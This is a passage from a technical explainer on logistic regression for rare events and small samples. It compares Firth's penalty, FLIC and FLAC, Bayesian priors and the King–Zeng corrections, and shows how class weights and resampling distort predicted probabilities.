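Beyond a slope of 2, the log-likelihood can rise by at most 0.42, while the penalty term falls by about 1 for each unit increase in slope. Their sum peaks at a slope of about 1.1, which gives a risk of 25% at x = 3 and 75% at x = 5.

The penalty term falls because a steep slope pushes the fitted probabilities towards zero and one, where the weights πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) vanish. Kosmidis and Firth proved that if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, the determinant tends to zero whenever any coefficient goes to infinity, whichever path the coefficients take. Its logarithm then goes to minus infinity, and since the log-likelihood can't rise above zero, the penalized log-likelihood must reach its maximum at finite coefficients. Heinze and Schemper had conjectured this in 2002 after extensive simulations.

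The theorem holds for any positive multiple of the log determinant, so a weaker penalty also guarantees finite estimates. Puhr and colleagues describe a proposal by Elgmati and coauthors to use a multiplier of 0.1 instead of ½. In the table of 105 people, this adds 0.1 to each count and gives risks of 5.1% and 21.2%.

When a group of m cases has its own coefficient and no events, Firth's method predicts a risk of 0.5/(m + 1) for that group. In the separated sample of Šinkovec and colleagues, m is 20, so the predicted risk is 2.4%. The true risk is 4.5%, and cross-validated ridge predicts 1 in 8.9 million. For the ten carriers of a rare marker, none of whom had the event, Firth's method predicts 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for everyone else, and ten carriers are too few to support a larger difference.

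With a continuous feature there is no such floor. The slope of 1.1 in the eight-case example is moderate, but at x = −10 it gives a logit of −15.4, a risk of about 1 in 5 million. Firth's correction keeps the coefficients finite, but extrapolating can still produce extreme predictions.

### Why probabilities move towards one half

Kosmidis and Firth show that the determinant is largest when every coefficient, including the intercept, is zero, because a case's weight peaks at a predicted probability of one half. They also prove that the determinant's logarithm is a concave function of the fitted probabilities, so its contours enclose convex regions around the point where every probability is one half. Firth's fitted probabilities always lie inside the contour that passes through the maximum likelihood ones, and in that sense they are closer to one half.

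Closeness here depends on the information matrix, not on the ordinary distance between coefficients, so the coefficients don't always shrink. They usually do, because maximum likelihood tends to bias them away from zero, roughly in proportion to their size.

The table of 105 people is an exception. The intercept moves towards zero, from −2.94 to −2.85, but the slope grows from 1.56 to 1.76, which raises the odds ratio from 4.75 to 5.79. Adding half an event raises the logit much more in the group of five than in the group of 100. Bias reduction requires this larger rise. If the true risks were 5% and 20%, the leading bias of the logit would be about −0.09 in the large group and −0.38 in the small one, so maximum likelihood would tend to underestimate the difference between their logits. An analyst who assumes that Firth's method always makes effects more conservative could be misled by a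 rare risk factor like this one.

The effect on the average prediction follows from the intercept's equation. The leverages sum to p + 1, so the pseudo-cases add (p + 1)/2 events and the same number of non-events. Maximum likelihood on the enlarged data makes the mean prediction there equal to the share of events:

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (n + p + 1)

This formula only roughly approximates the mean prediction over the original cases, because high-leverage cases count for more in the enlarged data. For the table of 105 people, it gives 7/107, or 6.5%, compared with an actual mean of 6.38% and an observed rate of 5.71%. The next table applies the formula to samples of 1,000 cases.

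| Events | Observed rate | 1 feature | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.60% | 0.80% | 1.04% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.10% | 1.29% | 1.53% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 5.09% | 5.27% | 5.49% |

When the event is rare, Firth's method predicts roughly half an event too many for each coefficient. With 5 events and 10 features, this roughly doubles the average predicted risk. As Puhr and colleagues observe, the relative error is largest with few events and many features, the conditions in which people tend to use Firth's method.

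Firth's method can otherwise work well with many features. Kosmidis and Firth cite experiments in which the number of features grew in proportion to the sample size, and Firth's method estimated coefficients markedly better than maximum likelihood. For strongly correlated features, Gao and Shen proposed adding an L2 penalty to Firth's, but the analyst must then choose the penalty strength λ, which Firth's method alone does not require.

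### FLIC and FLAC

Puhr and colleagues proposed two ways to bring the mean prediction back to the observed event rate. FLIC stands for Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction:

1. Fit the model by Firth's method.
2. For each case, calculate the linear predictor without the intercept.
3. Fit a new intercept by maximum likelihood, adding the sum from step 2 as a fixed quantity, known as an offset.
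4. Use this intercept with Firth's slopes.

The new intercept's score equation makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events. In the table of 105 people, FLIC lowers both groups' logits by 0.12 and leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

FLAC, Firth's logistic regression with added covariate, goes back to the pseudo-cases:

1. Fit the model by Firth's method and keep the leverages hᵢ.
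2. Stack three copies of the data. The first has the original outcomes and weight 1, the second has the original outcomes and weight hᵢ/2, and the third has the opposite outcomes and weight hᵢ/2.
3. Create a new feature g that is 0 in the first copy and 1 in the other two.
4. Fit the model with g as an extra feature by maximum likelihood, and predict with g = 0.

Without g, the last step would return Firth's estimates. Including g gives the pseudo-cases their own baseline, so their event rate of one half no longer raises the predictions for real cases. The pseudo-cases still affect the slopes, which both sets of cases share. In the table of 105 people, the pseudo-cases consist of half an event and half a non-event in each group. They show no association, so they pull the shared slope down to 1.31.

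| Method | Without the risk factor | With the risk factor | Mean prediction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 20% | 5.71% | 4.75 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25% | 6.38% | 5.79 |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% | 5.79 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% | 3.72 |

FLIC and FLAC give the same average prediction but differ for the five people at high risk, whose predictions are above the observed 20% with FLIC and below it with FLAC. With only one event among those five people, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. FLIC suits someone who wants to report Firth's odds ratios and matching predictions from one model, while FLAC gives up some of the bias correction to get more shrinkage.

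Both methods can handle separation, but if the sample has no events, they predict a risk of zero for everyone because their mean prediction must equal the observed event rate. Firth's correction alone still gives a positive risk.

### Average risks and risk differences

Researchers often use a logistic model to compare average risks instead of predicting individual ones. In regression standardisation, also called g-computation, they fit a model with an exposure and other features, predict everyone's risk as if all had been exposed and again as if none had, and compare the two averages. Bias in the predicted probabilities directly affects this comparison.

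In *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) warn about this for rare diseases. Their example has 2,717 patients in Japan who had surgery for joint disease, 15 of whom developed an infection at the surgical site. The exposure is smoking, and the model adjusts for a two-level rating of the patient's general health.

| Method | Risk if all smoked | Risk if none smoked | Difference in points | Ratio |
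|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.71% | 0.48% | 1.24 | 3.60 |
| Firth | 2.16% | 0.51% | 1.65 | 4.20 |
| FLIC | 1.95% | 0.46% | 1.49 | 4.24 |
| FLAC | 1.47% | 0.49% | 0.98 | 3.01 |

Firth's method raises the risk difference by a third, but the data are too sparse to determine which row is right. Only six smokers were in the poorer health group, and the single infection among them contributes 0.70 of the 1.71 points in the first row.

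Hashibe and colleagues ran simulations with ten yes-or-no confounders. With 2,500 observations, an event rate of 0.5% and correlated confounders, the average risks predicted with Firth's correction were 50% to 95% too high. The formula for the mean prediction implies a similar excess of 47%, given 12.5 expected events and 12 coefficients. FLIC and FLAC had smaller biases. Maximum likelihood was off by 10% to 45% in the samples where it gave an answer, but separation prevented an answer in as many as 90% of samples.

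Risk ratios were much less biased. The bias in the logarithm of the risk ratio was at most 3% for all the regression methods, because for a rare event the risk ratio is close to the odds ratio, which Firth's method estimates well. Hashibe and colleagues found the bias in average risks negligible when there was no separation and events were not extremely rare, but they could not give an event rate below which the bias matters.

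With adjustment for many more features, maximum likelihood had no finite solution for the surgical data. Firth's method estimated the infection risk without smoking at 0.8%, although only 12 of the 2,522 non-smokers (0.48%) had an infection. FLIC and FLAC both estimated it at 0.5%.

FLIC and FLAC guarantee that the average predicted probability matches the observed event rate only for the whole sample, but comparing two groups requires the predicted total to be right in each group. In the surgical example with one health rating, FLIC predicts 3.4 infections among the smokers, who had 3, and 11.6 among the non-smokers, who had 12.

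Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*, explain why this matters in a randomised trial. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted probabilities in each treatment arm add up to the number of events observed there. In large trials, this keeps the estimated average effect accurate even if the model is wrong. Firth's penalty removes this property. Alene and colleagues restore it by fitting a second logistic regression that has an intercept, a treatment coefficient and the logit of Firth's prediction as an offset. This extends FLIC's intercept correction to both arms.

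On the surgical data, this step gives average risks of 1.72% and 0.48%, almost the same as those from maximum likelihood. But it brings separation back if one arm has no events, because the predictions in that arm must then add up to zero.

*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* found a bias in the opposite direction in small trials with common events. It simulated trials of 30 to 150 patients with a 20% response rate in the control group. When the treatment worked, Firth's method with FLIC underestimated the risk difference on average.

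The half-counts explain both results. If two arms have m patients each and the model has no other features, Firth's risk difference is the observed difference multiplied by m/(m + 1). With 15 patients per arm and response rates of 20% and 50%, Firth's method reduces the difference from 30 points to 28.1, and FLIC reduces it to 27.8. With 75 patients per arm, Firth's method reduces the difference by only 1.3%. In the surgical data, the smokers were a small group with a rare outcome, so the added half-events raised their estimated risk much more than the non-smokers'.

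The bias may be worth accepting in these trials, because Firth's method with FLIC had a smaller root mean squared error than the alternatives and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time. However, it had lower power to detect an effect in the smallest trials.

That good coverage does not extend to models with many features. Alene and colleagues simulated trials with 100 patients, 40 features and an outcome that more than half the patients had. With Firth's method and their correction, the estimated effect had almost no bias, but its standard error averaged 0.055 when the true variation was 0.114. Only 64% of the 95% intervals contained the true effect. The standard error was too small because it was calculated from the model's errors on the same outcomes the model had been fitted to. A similar estimator that predicted each patient's outcome from a model fitted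 to other patients had 92% coverage.

### Software

The main R package is logistf. *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression*, by Heinze, Ploner and colleagues, documents version 1.26.1, built in May 2026. The function logistf() fits Firth's method, and flic() and flac() fit the two modifications. By default, logistf() leaves the intercept uncorrected, so predicted risks for a rare event should come from logistf() with flic = TRUE, or from flic() or flac(). The setting tau multiplies the log determinant and defaults to 0.5.

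Another R package, brglm2, which Kosmidis maintains, also fits Firth's method. The package mclogit offers the correction as an option, described in *Bias reduction using Firth's penalized likelihood technique*. Stata users can install firthlogit, a module that Coveney released in 2008 and last revised in 2021 (*FIRTHLOGIT*).

Any program that accepts case weights can also fit Firth's method through the pseudo-cases. The user recalculates the leverages after each fit and repeats until the coefficients stop changing. In scikit-learn, the user also has to turn off the default L2 penalty, or the result will combine both penalties.

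## What do priors and Bayesian averaging offer instead?

Firth's correction has a fixed strength, but its assumption about the size of an effect is hard to state. A prior distribution makes that assumption explicit by describing which coefficients the analyst finds plausible before seeing the outcomes. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes which coefficients are plausible afterwards and how uncertain they are. When events are rare, averaging a prediction over that uncertainty can change it several-fold.

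### The L2 penalty as a prior on odds ratios

The logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and variance v is −β²/(2v) plus a constant. Adding one such term per slope to the log-likelihood gives the ridge objective with λ = 1/v, so the ridge estimate is the peak of the posterior under a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Each λ therefore implies a 95% range for the odds ratio per unit of the feature, from 1/U to U, where

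λ = (1.96 / log U)²

| λ | Standard deviation of the prior | 95% range for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1/1.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1/4 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/7 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1/16 to 16 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1/490 to 490 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1/10⁸⁵¹ to 10⁸⁵¹ |

Šinkovec and colleagues took the range of 1/4 to 4 from Sullivan and Greenland, who judged it plausible in one application, and called 1/16 to 16 weakly informative. The last row shows the λ they obtained by cross-validation on their separated sample of 100 cases, which would be hard to defend as a belief about a medical risk factor.

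The predictor's unit matters as much as λ. For the rare marker that 10 of 1,000 patients carried, λ = 1 on the 0/1 scale means that carrying it probably changes the odds by no more than a factor of 7. Standardising puts carriers and non-carriers ten units apart, which raises that limit to about 360 million for the same λ. In his 2019 blog post *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn*, Andrew Gelman defends the library's choice to have a default prior (the λ = 1 row) but agrees with a critic that users should scale their features before applying it.

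### When the belief is wrong

If an analyst fixes λ before seeing the outcomes instead of tuning it, a single event in a small group can't move λ from one end of a grid to the other. This is why fixed-λ ridge gave steadier calibration slopes than cross-validated ridge in the simulations described earlier. But this approach requires a prior that is roughly right.

The earlier formula for the mean squared error of a shrunken slope shows how roughly. With information I about a slope whose true value is β, ridge has a smaller error than maximum likelihood whenever

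β² < 2/λ + 1/I

The prior's standard deviation is 1/√λ. Shrinkage reduces mean squared error when the true slope is within about 1.4 prior standard deviations of zero, a range that contains 84% of the prior's probability, and increases it when the slope is farther from zero. For example, with λ = 2, I = 10 and a true slope of 2, the mean squared error is 0.18 under ridge and 0.10 under maximum likelihood.

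A prior that is too wide, by contrast, leaves the predictions too extreme. In the five-feature simulations of Šinkovec and colleagues, the standardised slopes in the moderate-effects scenarios ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, with a root mean square of 0.27. The prior for λ = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.71, whereas a prior matched to those slopes would have had λ near 14, or near 28 once five irrelevant features were added to the model. Šinkovec and colleagues suggest giving each coefficient its own prior variance if possible, and choosing the weaker penalty when in doubt about the range.

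A prior can be useful even when it conflicts with what is already known. In *Regression and Other Stories*, Gelman and colleagues refitted their models of election polls with the default prior of the R function stan_glm, which is centred on zero. This gave a reasonable coefficient for Black respondents in 1964, when none of the 87 preferred the Republican, and barely changed the estimates for other election years. Yet Gelman and colleagues had no doubt that the coefficient was negative, and from the other years they would have guessed a value between −2 and −5 for 2004. A hierarchical model could use that knowledge, because it estimates each election's coefficient partly from the data for other elections. METR applies the same idea when it shrinks each AI model's slope towards the average slope.

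### The log-F prior

In 2015 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia proposed another default. Their log-F(m,m) prior adds the following to the log-likelihood for each slope:

mβ/2 − m log(1 + e^β)

This is the log-likelihood of m/2 events and m/2 non-events that all have a logit of β. Any software that accepts case weights can therefore apply the prior if the user adds two records per feature, an event and a non-event, each with weight m/2. In both records the feature equals 1 and every other column equals 0, including the intercept column, which is 1 in the original data. Maximum likelihood on the enlarged data then gives the penalised estimates. As *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* points out, m is the number of observations that the prior adds. In Stata, the penlogit command creates these records automatically. Discacciati,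 Orsini and Greenland (2015) present it in *Approximate Bayesian logistic regression via penalized likelihood by data augmentation*.

Under this prior the odds ratio has an F distribution with m and m degrees of freedom. Its 95% range is 1/648 to 648 for m = 1 and 1/39 to 39 for m = 2. Greenland and Mansournia recommend m = 1 as the default. An analyst can also choose the range first and then find the matching m, as *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* describes. A conservative range of 1/40 to 40 leads to m = 2.

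For small slopes, a log-F(m,m) prior acts like an L2 penalty with λ = m/4. For large slopes, its penalty grows in proportion to the slope rather than to its square, so it shrinks strong effects less than L2 does when the data support them.

Greenland and Mansournia put no prior on the intercept, which keeps the mean prediction equal to the event rate. Gelman (2014) broadly agrees but is reluctant to leave the intercept without any prior, because analysts sometimes split a data set and fit each piece separately, and a piece with no events then gets a predicted risk of zero.

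### When Firth's prior contradicts the data

Greenland and Mansournia object to Firth's penalty as a default because it depends on the observed features. The prior it implies for one odds ratio changes when the analyst adds another feature or when the features are more strongly correlated, so it can't represent a fixed belief about that odds ratio. Gelman makes the same criticism. The penalty can also push an estimate outside the range between the centre of the prior and the maximum likelihood estimate, whereas a compromise between prior and data should fall inside it.

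In the table of 105 people, Firth's slope of 1.76 was slightly above the maximum likelihood slope of 1.56. The difference can be much larger when the event is rarer. Suppose none of 10 carriers of a marker had the event, while 10 of 990 non-carriers did. The maximum likelihood slope is minus infinity and the prior is centred on zero, so any compromise between them should be negative. Firth's method adds half an event and half a non-event to each group, which gives carriers a risk of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and non-carriers a risk of 1.1%. The slope is therefore +1.5, and the marker appears to more than quadruple the odds even though no carrier had the event. FLIC doesn't fix this, because it keeps Firth's slopes.

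*Separation and rare events* reports this reversal in simulations and in an empirical example from political science. It arises in large samples when both the event and the feature are rare, and independent priors centred on zero can avoid it. With log-F(1,1) in the marker example, the slope is −0.30 and the predicted risks are 0.74% for carriers and 1.0% for non-carriers, which is sensible given that none of the ten carriers had an event.

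Firth's method is designed to reduce bias over repeated samples, so a single odd estimate may not count against it. But the bias can still be large when the sample is this sparse. If carriers really had a 1% risk, ten of them would have 0.1 events on average, and Firth's estimate of their logit would average about −2.9, when the true value is −4.6. The method removes only the leading term of the bias, and the later terms are not small in such a sparse sample.

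*Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) criticises the same prior as too strong. Under separation, the prior often gave smaller estimates and narrower confidence intervals than even highly sceptical priors chosen by hand.

### The Cauchy prior

In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) observed that a change of 5 in the logit moves a probability from about 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. Few features have effects that large. They wanted a prior that would discourage such effects and require no knowledge of the application. They first scaled the features by Gelman's convention, described earlier, under which one unit of a continuous feature spans two standard deviations. They then used Cauchy priors centred at 0, with scale 2.5 for each slope and 10 for the intercept.

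The prior on the intercept is wider to allow for rare events. A scale of 2.5 would suggest that an average case has a risk between 1% and 99%, which makes no sense for an uncommon disease.

To set the scale, they started from the likelihood of half a success and half a failure, which is the log-F(1,1) density. A t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and scale 2.5 closely matches it. They then chose the Cauchy distribution, a t distribution with 1 degree of freedom, because its long tails allow an occasional very large coefficient. The scaling also restrains interactions. A product of three yes-or-no features, each coded −½ or ½, is either −⅛ or ⅛, so the same prior implies effects a quarter the size of a single feature's.

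In cross-validation on a collection of data sets, Cauchy priors predicted better on average than existing implementations of normal priors and Laplace priors, which underlie the lasso. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) found that, in a lupus study with 55 patients, the Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 contributed about as much information as 2 to 6 observations.

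The prior is weaker than its motivation suggests. It gives 30% probability to changes of more than 5 in the logit and 16% to changes of more than 10. Gelman wrote in 2014 that the prior is too weak in general and that he had been moving towards stronger priors in his own work.

The next table shows the results of applying several priors to two small samples used earlier, with the features coded 0 or 1 and the intercept left free. In the sample of 105 people, one of the five with the risk factor had the event. In the separated sample, none of the 20 observations with x = 0 had the event, although their true risk was 4.5%.

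| Prior on the slope | 95% range for the odds ratio | Slope, 105 people | Risk with the risk factor | Slope, separated sample | Risk for x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1.56 | 20% | infinite | 0% |
| Normal, λ = 2 | 1/4 to 4 | 0.31 | 7.5% | 0.58 | 5.8% |
| Normal, λ = 0.5 | 1/16 to 16 | 0.83 | 11.7% | 1.27 | 3.2% |
| log-F(2,2) | 1/39 to 39 | 0.86 | 11.9% | 1.35 | 2.9% |
| log-F(1,1) | 1/648 to 648 | 1.14 | 14.8% | 1.87 | 1.8% |
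| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | beyond 10 trillion | 1.08 | 14.2% | 1.83 | 1.9% |

The log-F(1,1) and Cauchy priors give nearly the same answers, although the priors' 95% ranges differ enormously. This is because the likelihood in both samples rules out the far tail in one direction, and the two priors have similar shapes over moderate slopes.

Because the Cauchy prior has long tails, the posterior average of a slope can be infinite even when the posterior peak is finite. Suppose a single feature separates the sample. As its slope β grows, the likelihood levels off, so the posterior falls only as fast as the prior, like 1/β². Computing the average slope means adding up β × 1/β² = 1/β over all large β, and that sum grows without limit. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, worked out exactly when the posterior means exist under separation.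 The 2008 paper reported posterior peaks, which are finite. Average probabilities are also finite, since a probability can't exceed 1.

### What a prior on slopes implies for probabilities

*Logistic regression models* (2025) warns that a prior that looks vague for the coefficients can be highly informative about the probabilities. In a model with no features, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 for the intercept puts 65% of its probability on risks below 1% or above 99%, because the corresponding logits, −4.6 and 4.6, are less than half a standard deviation from zero.

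Adding features has the same effect. With p standardised features and independent normal priors, the prior variance of a typical case's logit, excluding the intercept, is about p/λ. With λ = 1 and 100 features, the logit's prior standard deviation is about 10. The prior on each slope is reasonable, but together the priors imply that most predictions will be extreme. This helps explain why an L2 penalty can leave saturated probabilities in a model with many features. A prior standard deviation of 2 for the logits requires λ = p/4, which is 25 for 100 features.

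### Averaging over uncertain coefficients

So far every prediction has come from a single set of coefficients. Bayesian prediction instead draws many sets from the posterior, calculates the probability from each and takes the mean.

Suppose a case's logit has a posterior mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. At −4 the probability is 1.8%. One standard deviation lower it is 0.25%, and one standard deviation higher it is 11.9%. The probability can rise much further above 1.8% than it can fall below it, so high draws raise the average far more than low draws reduce it. If the posterior is normal, the average probability is 6.8%.

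King and Zeng argue that ignoring this uncertainty makes predicted probabilities of rare events too small. They derived an approximation that needs no simulation. If π is the probability calculated from bias-corrected coefficients and V is the variance of the logit, the average is about π + C, where

C = (0.5 − π) π(1 − π) V

C is half the curvature of the logistic curve times the variance. It is positive when π is below one half and zero when the coefficients are known exactly.

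They call π + C the approximate Bayesian estimator. They also considered π − C, the approximate unbiased estimator. Even if the estimated logit is right on average over repeated samples, the curvature makes π too high on average by about C, so subtracting C removes the bias. The curvature can therefore justify adding or subtracting C, depending on whether the aim is to average over uncertainty in one sample or to be right on average over many samples.

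| Standard deviation of a logit of −4 | Exact average | π + C | π − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 5.2% | −1.6% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 9.5% | −5.9% |

For rare events, π − C becomes negative once the variance of the logit exceeds about 2. Puhr and colleagues note that the definition of π − C does not restrict it to values between 0 and 1.

King and Zeng prefer π + C because it had the lowest root mean squared error in their simulations. With 1,000 cases, 2.8% events and one normally distributed feature, the methods performed about equally for cases with low values of the feature. For high values, where the predicted risks are larger and vary most between samples, π + C was clearly better. They would use π − C only in special situations, such as combining many small studies, where a shared bias would not average out.

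They also measured how much π + C differs from ordinary maximum likelihood. With 500 cases and about 14 events, the largest difference in predicted risk was about 3 percentage points. With 20,000 cases and about 30 events, it was still 1.8 points. However, they searched feature values up to five standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of this size would have almost no cases that far out.

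Puhr and colleagues reply that π + C makes the average prediction worse. When the coefficients come from Firth's method, C equals hᵢ(½ − πᵢ) for case i, where hᵢ is the leverage. Firth's method adds this term to the intercept's score equation, so the C values sum over the sample to the surplus of predicted over observed events. Adding C to the predictions doubles that surplus, and subtracting C removes it.

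In the table of 105 people this works out neatly:

| Method | Without the risk factor | With the risk factor | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | 5.4% | 25% | 6.4% |
| π + C | 5.9% | 30% | 7.0% |
| π − C | 5.0% | 20% | 5.7% |

Here π − C equals the observed proportions. The same is true in any model that gives every group its own probability, so a group with no events again gets a predicted risk of zero, which Firth's method had prevented.

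The surplus in π + C arises partly because King and Zeng average over a normal distribution centred on the estimated coefficients, with no further prior information. Under this distribution, a logit of −2 is as plausible as one of −6, although most people's risks are low in a population with rare events. An informative prior would narrow the posterior and reduce the correction.

Under separation, averaging without a proper prior gives absurd results. R estimated the Philadelphia 76ers' log-odds of beating the San Antonio Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97. Averaging over a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives the 76ers a 49% chance of winning, although they had lost all 17 of their games.

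### A weaker Firth penalty and smoothed targets

If the main objection to Firth's method is that its average prediction is too high, one response is to weaken the penalty, as Elgmati and colleagues proposed in 2015. With their multiplier of 0.1, the penalty adds about a tenth of an event per coefficient instead of half. With 5 events in 1,000 cases and 10 features, the mean prediction would be roughly 0.61%, compared with 1.04% under Firth's method and an observed rate of 0.5%.

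The weaker penalty also protects less against extreme predictions. For the 20 cases without an event in the separated sample, it estimates a risk of 0.5%, compared with 2.4% from Firth's method and a true risk of 4.5%. FLIC removes the excess from the average predicted risk without weakening the penalty on the slopes, so it seems the better choice when the only problem is that the average is too high.

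John Platt proposed a related safeguard for recalibration in 1999. Platt was converting the scores of support vector machines, which are not probabilities, by fitting a logistic curve to them. A good classifier may separate a small sample perfectly, and the fitted curve then becomes infinitely steep. Platt's solution was to replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. With N₁ events and N₀ non-events, these are

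(N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) for events and 1/(N₀ + 2) for non-events

With 10 events and 990 non-events, the targets are 0.917 for events and 0.001 for non-events. As a logit goes to infinity, the log-likelihood now goes to minus infinity, because every case counts partly as an event and partly as a non-event. If the score takes only two values and separates the classes perfectly, the fitted probabilities equal the targets.

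Smoothing the targets changes the average prediction only slightly unless events are very few. The predictions add up to 10.2 events when the sample has 10, but to 1.7 when 1 of 1,000 cases has the event. Smoothing also flattens the curve most when evidence is scarce, because each event's target is 0.67 in a sample with one event and 0.99 in a sample with a hundred.

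## Do class weights and resampling help?

Analysts often rebalance rare-event data before fitting, as they are commonly advised to do, so that events and non-events count equally. In logistic regression, this mainly adds a constant to every logit. The ranking of cases hardly changes, but the predicted probabilities become far too high unless the analyst removes the constant afterwards.

### How rebalancing changes the base rate

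Random undersampling discards non-events until the two classes are the same size, and random oversampling duplicates events. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial events. It places each new case at a random point on the line between a real event and one of its nearest neighbours (usually five) among the other events. Class weights leave the data unchanged and multiply each event's term in the log-likelihood, which has nearly the same effect as duplicating events.

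The advice to use class weights or resampling comes from classification. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time but useless. Logistic regression with a 50% cut-off often gives much the same result, because few or no patients have a predicted risk that high.

The table used earlier has 105 people, with 6 events and 99 non-events. Giving each event a weight of 99/6 = 16.5 gives the two classes equal total weight. The 5 events among the 100 people without the risk factor now count as 82.5 against 95 non-events, so their predicted risk is 46% instead of 5%. For the five people with the risk factor, the one event counts as 16.5 against 4 non-events, so their predicted risk is 80% instead of 20%. The odds ratio is still 4.75 because weighting multiplies the odds in both groups by 16.5.

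Rebalancing also weakens an L2 penalty. With ten events in 1,000 cases, λ = 10 roughly halves the slope of a standardised feature. Balanced class weights raise the apparent information about that slope from about 10 to about 250, so the same λ removes only 4% of the slope. The slope still needs as much shrinkage, because the sample still has only ten events. Duplicating the events until there are 990 raises the apparent information to about 495, which makes the usual standard errors about seven times too small.

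Oversampling the events does not remove separation. Duplicates have the same predictor values as the original events, and SMOTE's synthetic events lie between real ones, so any linear boundary that separates the real events from the non-events also separates the artificial ones. Undersampling can create separation by removing the non-events that overlapped with the events.

### Putting the base rate back

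Political scientists and epidemiologists often collect balanced samples on purpose, for example by studying every war and only a few of the many peaceful pairs of countries. King and Zeng describe a standard way to recover correct probabilities from such a sample, called prior correction. If τ is the event rate in the population and ȳ is the rate in the sample, the analyst fits the model as usual, keeps the slopes and replaces the intercept with

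β₀ − log[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

This works because keeping every event and a random 1 in 99 of the non-events multiplies the odds by 99, whatever the predictor values. This adds a constant, log 99 ≈ 4.6, on the logit scale, and subtracting it restores the original odds.

Suppose the true event rate is 1% and the training set is balanced. A prediction of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 1/99, or a probability of 1%. A prediction of 90% means odds of 9, which become 9/99, or 1/11, a probability of 8.3%.

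| Prediction from balanced data | True rate 10% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |

The intercept correction requires random selection within each outcome class. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients also differ in their willingness to seek care and in having found the right specialist, and changing the intercept cannot remove these differences. SMOTE also violates the requirement because its artificial events are not a random sample of real ones.

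An alternative is to weight the sample back to the population, giving each event a weight of τ/ȳ and each non-event (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the example, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. Class weights do the reverse, moving the data away from the population's base rate. Wang proved that prior correction gives more precise estimates than weighting back when the model is right, but King and Zeng prefer weighting back in most cases where τ is known because it is more robust when the model is wrong. The usual standard errors then need correcting.

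### Calibration and ranking after rebalancing

The main simulation study of rebalancing in logistic regression is by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They varied the sample size (2,500 or 5,000), the number of features (3, 6, 12 or 24) and the event rate (30%, 10% or 1%), and simulated 2,000 data sets for each of the 24 combinations. They fitted maximum likelihood and cross-validated ridge models to the original data and to versions rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on 100,000 new cases.

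The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to every logit to make the average prediction right on new data. It should be zero, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. For models fitted to the original data, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. After rebalancing, they were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Prior correction implies nearly the same values of −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6.

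Rebalancing did not compensate for this by improving ranking. The median c-statistic was never higher with rebalanced data than with the original data, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few events and many features.

Refitting the intercept on the original data removed nearly all the error in the average prediction, but it could not correct the slopes. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, gave calibration slopes below 1. SMOTE probably did so because the synthetic points it creates between two events lie closer to the centre of the events than the events themselves do, which makes the classes look more distinct than they are. With oversampling, copies of one event can end up in both the training and held-out parts of a cross-validation, which favours too small a λ.

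Refitting the intercept failed only for maximum likelihood after undersampling, with 2,500 cases, a 1% event rate and 24 features. Undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events, and separation was common. If no feature has an effect, the Candès–Sur threshold above which separation becomes likely is about 130 features for 2,500 cases with 1% events, but only 25 for 50 balanced cases.

Later studies extended these results to other algorithms. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, again with 2,000 data sets each. They tested six algorithms, each without rebalancing and with four rebalancing methods. At a 2% event rate, only models fitted without rebalancing had calibration intercepts centred on zero, although their calibration curves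 also varied widely between data sets.

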